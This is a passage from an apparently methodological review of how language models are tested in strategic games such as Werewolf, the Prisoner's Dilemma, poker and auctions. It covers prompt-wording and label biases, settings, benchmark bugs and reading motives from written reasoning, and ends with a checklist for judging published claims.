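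As an ordinary good player, GPT-3.5 identified other players' sides with 76.0% accuracy, compared with 71.8% for a simple program, but it won 22.2% of its games while the program won 38.2%. Light and colleagues concluded that the model could work out who was evil but not use this to make good decisions. The gap in wins could be chance, since they report only 30 games for GPT-3.5. They also withheld the voting record from the model to give it the same information as the program, so the test couldn't show whether the model learned anything from how others voted.

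Some newer rankings have a more basic problem, which is that many of the games contain errors. *MINDGAMES* (2026) reports on a 2025 contest that included Secret Mafia, a six-player relative of Werewolf. Of the 882 games in the final stage, 50.3% contained at least one error, such as an invalid move or an attempt to protect a player who was already out, so an agent could rank highly by surviving its opponents' errors. Skill also differed by role. One team raised its win rate as a villager from 16% to 60%, while its win rate as a mafia member was already between 88% and 96%. Several teams found that their models tended to avoid lying as mafia, which lowers a score but isn't evidence of poor judgment about votes.

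Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places on Kaggle's Werewolf leaderboard on January 22, 2026. Kelly, who announced the leaderboard alongside the poker contest, describes them comparing players' public claims with their voting patterns and using the inconsistencies to win over teammates. A model can do well at Werewolf by spotting lies or persuading others, even if it chooses its own votes poorly. Its result also depends on its teammates, who may ignore a correct accusation.

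Researchers have begun to separate these skills. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) measures how an accusation changes observers' beliefs about both the accuser and the accused. *Beyond Survival* (2025) gives models a moment from a recorded game and asks separately who the opponents are and whom to expel. It scores each vote by whether it matches the vote of the winning side's best player. A match is useful evidence of humanlike play, but a good player's vote isn't always the best one.

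Players can vote strategically without acting on any suspicion. *The Vote-Left Equilibrium* (2026) analyzes the television game *The Traitors* when loyal players have no information about who the traitors are. If the loyal players vote at random, traitors can coordinate their votes without anyone noticing. The loyal players do better to agree that everyone will vote for the person on their left, because a traitor who votes for anyone else then stands out.

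## How far can these results be trusted?

A model can get different scores on two tests with the same rules, payoffs and opponent, even when the tests differ only in the story in the prompt or the order of the options.

### The same game in a different story

Lorè and Heydari (2024), in *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure*, separated the effect of the payoffs from the effect of the story. They used four games in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. These are the payoffs to one player, as *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) lists them:

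| Game | Both cooperate | You cooperate, the other defects | You defect, the other cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 5 | 2 | 10 | 3 |
| Snowdrift | 5 | 3 | 10 | 2 |
| Stag Hunt | 10 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Prisoner's Delight | 10 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

Defecting always earns more in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and cooperating always earns more in the Prisoner's Delight. The researchers combined each game with five stories, including a summit between two nations, a meeting between company heads and a chat between friends. They ran each of the 20 combinations 300 times with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, all from 2023 or earlier.

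GPT-3.5 responded more to the story than to the payoffs, and mostly defected even in the Prisoner's Delight. GPT-4 responded mainly to the payoffs. It usually defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Snowdrift and cooperated in Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Delight. Lorè and Heydari call this a coarse distinction, because they expect a rational player to treat all four games differently. That criticism seems too harsh. Unless the other player is at least 5/6 likely to defect, defecting earns more in Snowdrift and cooperating earns more in Stag Hunt. A player with no idea what the other will do should therefore choose as GPT-4 did.

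The story about friends is better evidence of a problem because it raised cooperation in all three models. GPT-4 cooperated with a friend in the Prisoner's Dilemma even though the prompt told it to maximize its gains in a single meeting. *Same Game, Different Story* estimates that cooperation is about 31 percentage points higher among friends than in business, but it reuses older published rates and doesn't repeat the experiment on newer models. People also play differently when an experimenter renames a game, so the effect isn't unique to models.

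Newer tests still find that wording affects how models play. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) gave models realistic dilemmas, and their choices were more self-interested when the payoffs were stated as numbers. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) told models how similar they were to the other player. They cooperated less when the prompt phrased this as a difference, for example "20% different" instead of "80% similar". The clearest recent case comes from Zhu and colleagues' second-price auctions, where the best bid doesn't depend on what the model expects its rivals to bid. A new description of the same rules misled Claude Sonnet 5 but not GPT-5.

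None of these tests repeats the four-game, five-story design, so they can't show whether the effect has shrunk since 2023. The best remedy is to test the same payoffs in several stories and publish the result for each.

### Labels and the order of options

*Are Large Language Models Strategic Decision Makers?* (Herr, Acero and colleagues, 2024) tested smaller changes. The researchers called the two actions A and B, then varied which came first, which one meant cooperating, and whether each player cared about its own points or the common good. This gave 16 versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and 16 of Stag Hunt. They ran each version 100 times with four models that are now old, both with and without asking for reasoning first.

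Because the design is balanced, a model whose choices depended only on the payoffs and instructions would choose the second option half the time. In Stag Hunt, GPT-4o chose it about 75% of the time when it answered immediately. When it reasoned before answering, that share fell only if B was listed first, from 74% to 57%. GPT-3.5 chose the first option more often instead, but this bias was much smaller when it reasoned.

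The researchers also compared GPT-4o with people in a game like Stag Hunt. People usually chose B, the cooperative option, and so did GPT-4o. When the researchers swapped the labels so that B was the selfish option, GPT-4o still preferred B. If they had tested only the first version, they could have reported that the model cooperates as people do.

Reasoning models may be more consistent. Wang and colleagues scored how much a model's answers change when the two players in a game trade places, with 0 as the best score. GPT-4o scored 28.5 when it answered immediately and 7.8 when it reasoned first, while Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek's reasoning model both scored 0.2. But a model that solves every game automatically gets a perfect score, so the 0.2 scores mostly reflect accuracy on an easy test.

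The problem persists in recent research. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), models put too much probability on the action called A even when it was listed second, so the bias came from the letter, not its position. Asking the models to state their beliefs about the opponent's strategy removed much of the bias. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) always names the options A and B in that order, and acknowledges that the effect of this choice is unresolved.

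The usual remedy is to randomize. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) labels the options in each trial with one of six pairs of letters, such as J and F, picked at random, and shuffles the order of the options in every round. The pairs come from Akata and colleagues, who chose letters that don't suggest cooperation or defection.

Randomizing the order of the options stops a preference for one position from looking like a preference for cooperation, but it can also hide the bias. If the equilibrium is to choose between two actions with equal probability, a model that always picks the first option will appear to mix perfectly, because each action is listed first about half the time. Researchers should therefore also publish results separately for each order.

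Consistency alone doesn't show skill. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) reverses the list of options and measures how often a model's choice changes. An agent that always takes the first option changes its choice every time, while one that always repeats the same action name never does, so it gets a perfect score even though it ignores the game.

### What was the model trying to do?

In the Prisoner's Dilemma used by Herr and colleagues, two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Whatever the other player does, defecting earns a player one more point than cooperating but lowers the pair's total by one. The right choice therefore depends on whether a player is trying to maximize its own points or the pair's total.

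If the prompt doesn't state what a model should aim for, a researcher can't tell whether cooperating was a mistake. For example, *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) tells models that they are rational agents playing "for real payoffs", but this leaves unclear whose payoffs count. Its description of the Prisoner's Dilemma also states that the equilibrium is for both players to defect. Because models are given the equilibrium, cooperating doesn't mean they failed to find it, and the test can't show whether they could have found it unaided.

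The remedy is to tell the model to maximize its own points, as Shadarevian and colleagues did with expected chips, and to check that it understands the game. A comprehension check asks, for example, what the model earns if it defects and the other player cooperates. Lorè and Heydari found that such errors can explain odd choices. GPT-3.5 justified one defection by treating 2 points as more than 3, and LLaMA-2 defected in the Prisoner's Delight after misreading the payoffs. For a model that cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma when the prompt states no aim, the combined results could mean the following:

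| Payoff questions | Choice when told to maximize its own points | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | Cooperates | It misunderstands the game |
| Right answers | Defects | It has a different aim unless the prompt sets one |
| Right answers | Cooperates | It doesn't follow the instruction, or it can't turn the payoffs into a choice |

The check should take place in a separate conversation, because questions about payoffs might make a model more self-interested, as the numbers did in GT-HarmBench. Many current models seem able to find the selfish answer, since the vast majority of those tested in that benchmark defected when given 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas with payoffs and no story. Cooperation in richer scenarios is therefore weak evidence that a model can't work out the equilibrium.

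Telling a model what to aim for can also introduce a bias. Herr and colleagues labeled the two moves in the Prisoner's Dilemma A and B, with each letter meaning cooperation in half of the prompts. When they asked GPT-3.5 to reason about the game and favor the common good, it chose A 78% of the time. When they told it to favor its own points, it chose B 70% of the time. The instruction therefore changed which letter the model chose more often than not, and affected its strategy less.

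### Effort, settings and cost

Many current models let users choose how much the model reasons before answering. Shadarevian and colleagues had four models play at low and high effort, with the same cards and against the same opponents. The 260 pairs of results give these average gains from higher effort:

| Model | Gain (chips per game) | 95% interval | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.53 | +0.40 to +0.60 | 30 |
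| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.37 | −0.31 to +1.21 | 104 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.19 | 0.00 to +0.36 | 94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.06 | −1.83 to +2.00 | 32 |

Only Gemini 3.1 Pro's gain is statistically significant, and it comes from three games, so its interval is probably too narrow. If effort made no difference, all four gains would still be positive by chance about one time in 16. The results suggest that more reasoning helps, but they don't show by how much.

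Even a modest gain matters when models' scores are close. GPT-5.4's gain of 0.19 is as large as its lead over Sonnet 4.6 in the main tournament. That tournament ran Sonnet 4.6 at its "max" setting and GPT-5.4 and Claude Fable 5.1 at "high". Companies define these settings differently, so two models at the same named setting may use different amounts of computation. Testing each model at several settings and reporting the cost would make the comparison fairer.

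A technical setting can make a model look weaker than it is. Shadarevian and colleagues repeated prompts to see whether models mix their actions, but three Google models ran with a fixed random seed, so they repeated their answers even if they would otherwise have varied them. In this test, Gemini 3.8 Flash's distance from the equilibrium mix was 0.28, where 0 means the two can't be told apart. In its tournament decisions, the distance was −0.01, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.06. The tournament figures are less precise, but they suggest that the seed caused most of the gap.

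Researchers need to take the same care with memory and tools. In *Poker Arena*, notes from earlier sessions seemed to help one model and hurt two others, though none of these effects was statistically significant. Models can also change during a study. When Shadarevian and colleagues replayed some matches with corrected software, the result changed significantly for one of the seven pairings, GPT-5.4 against GPT-6 Astra. They note that the models themselves may have changed since the tournament. Researchers can limit this problem by recording the exact model version, date, provider and every setting.

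Cost prevents researchers from testing many combinations of settings. Provost and colleagues spent $5,208 testing 14 language models on poker. GPT-5.4's 5,000 hands accounted for $1,915 of that, about 38 cents per hand, and each hand took nearly eight minutes. The model's result has a margin of error of ±7.3 big blinds per 100 hands. Narrowing that to ±2 would take about 67,000 hands, $25,500 and almost a year of running time. Even if GPT-5.3's result were also precise to ±2, its lead of 1.8 over GPT-5.4 would still be within the margin of error.

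### Mistakes in the test itself

A test's rules and software can be wrong too, as when the parser misread auction bids in Albayaydh and Zhao's study. Shadarevian and colleagues give an unusually detailed account of such faults in their own test. In the first audit, they and eight LLM auditors found errors in the rulebooks but none in the program that runs the games. Later checks found a bug in the program that had affected about 1% of matches. Another fault caused some games in the effort experiment to be played in the wrong version, and the researchers left those matches out of the results above.

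The researchers replayed all the matches in the two games with the bug and in two others with suspect auction rules. No model moved more than one place in the ranking, and no model's strength changed by more than 0.13 chips per game. They also recalculated the ratings without the games that had each type of rulebook error. Ratings moved by up to 0.28, but the three broad groups of models stayed the same. The groups look reliable, but the top four models are only 0.09 apart, so errors of this size could change which one ranks first.

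Both players read the same rulebook and swap seats, so a mistake in the rulebook can't favor one seat, but it can still favor a model that happens to guess a missing rule. To test for this, the researchers corrected individual sentences in the rulebook and gave models the same decisions again. Correcting the sentence about when players pay a hidden cost changed no decisions in 12 games, but correcting one about an auction changed one model's bids.

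Automatic checks help, but they still require human judgment. When a model rebuilt the 50 games from their rulebooks, the process produced 82 warnings. People had to investigate each one, and most came from mistakes in the rebuilding. Researchers should publish the rules and code, list the known faults and replay the affected matches. Shadarevian and colleagues could not replay 58 affected matches and kept them in the data. Removing every pair that contained one would have changed no rating by more than about 0.01.

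### Reading motives from written reasoning

A model's written reasoning is most useful when researchers can compare it with the facts. Provost and colleagues could tell that GPT-5.3 had misdescribed its cards because they knew which cards it held. It is much harder to establish whether a model bluffed because it expected a fold, or cooperated because it valued fairness.

Researchers often use another language model to judge a model's reasoning. In Shadarevian and colleagues' study, the judge scored each move from 0 to 3 for planning, with 3 for considering several possible future situations. In games where the best action depends most on how the deal unfolds, each extra point was associated with 0.93 more chips than in other games. Such a judge can show that a kind of reasoning appears in the text and tends to accompany better results.

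The study by Shadarevian and colleagues can't establish that the reasoning caused the better results. They observe that a model may reason more about its hand because the hand is decisive in that position. The finding about planning also depends on how they measure complexity, since with their earlier set of measures the association falls to 0.40 and is not statistically significant. The agreement between the study's four judges makes it less likely that the results reflect a quirk of one judge. But all four read the same text with the same scoring guide, so their agreement doesn't show that the text reveals why the model chose its moves.

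Judges can also be biased. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) had five models compare two summaries that the same language model had written. Labeling one as written by a language model and the other as written by traditional software shifted 29 to 51% of the judges' verdicts toward the summary the label favored. The task wasn't a game, but verdicts on games could shift in the same way if the judge is shown which model is playing or who won. Researchers should hide both where they can. Poker Arena also avoids judges from the same model family as the player they score.

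Explanations that researchers request afterward are even weaker evidence. Lorè and Heydari got their main results by asking models only for an action, then asked for reasons in separate runs of selected cases. They warn that the stated reasons may not match what happens inside the model.

A better test is to change something that should affect the model's choice if its stated reason is true. If a model's stated reason for cooperating is friendship, researchers can replace the friend with a stranger and keep the payoffs the same. If cooperation doesn't fall, friendship was probably not the reason. In a similar test, Fish and colleagues inserted sentences about avoiding a price war into a model's plans and observed higher prices. This showed that the text could influence the model's choice, which a judge's score can't show.

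### A checklist for published claims

- **Wording:** Did the result hold in other stories? GPT-4 cooperated more with friends, although the payoffs were the same.
- **Labels and order:** Are there separate results for each arrangement? GPT-4o preferred B whether it meant cooperating or defecting.
- **Aim:** Did the prompt say whose payoff to maximize, and did the model understand the payoffs? LLaMA-2 defected in the Prisoner's Delight because it had misread them.
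- **Settings:** Do the researchers give the model version, date, effort, memory and tools? A fixed seed made Gemini 3.8 Flash look unable to mix its actions.
- **Source of the skill:** Could the model have memorized the game, or did an expert-written scaffold do much of the work?
- **Precision:** Is the lead larger than its margin of error? At $1,915 for 5,000 hands, many poker comparisons aren't precise enough.
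- **Faults:** Did anyone check the rules, the code and the fallback rule, then replay the affected matches? An audit by eight LLMs and the authors missed a bug in the card games.
- **Motives:** Did the researchers test the stated reason by changing the situation? Labels alone swayed the models that judged summaries.
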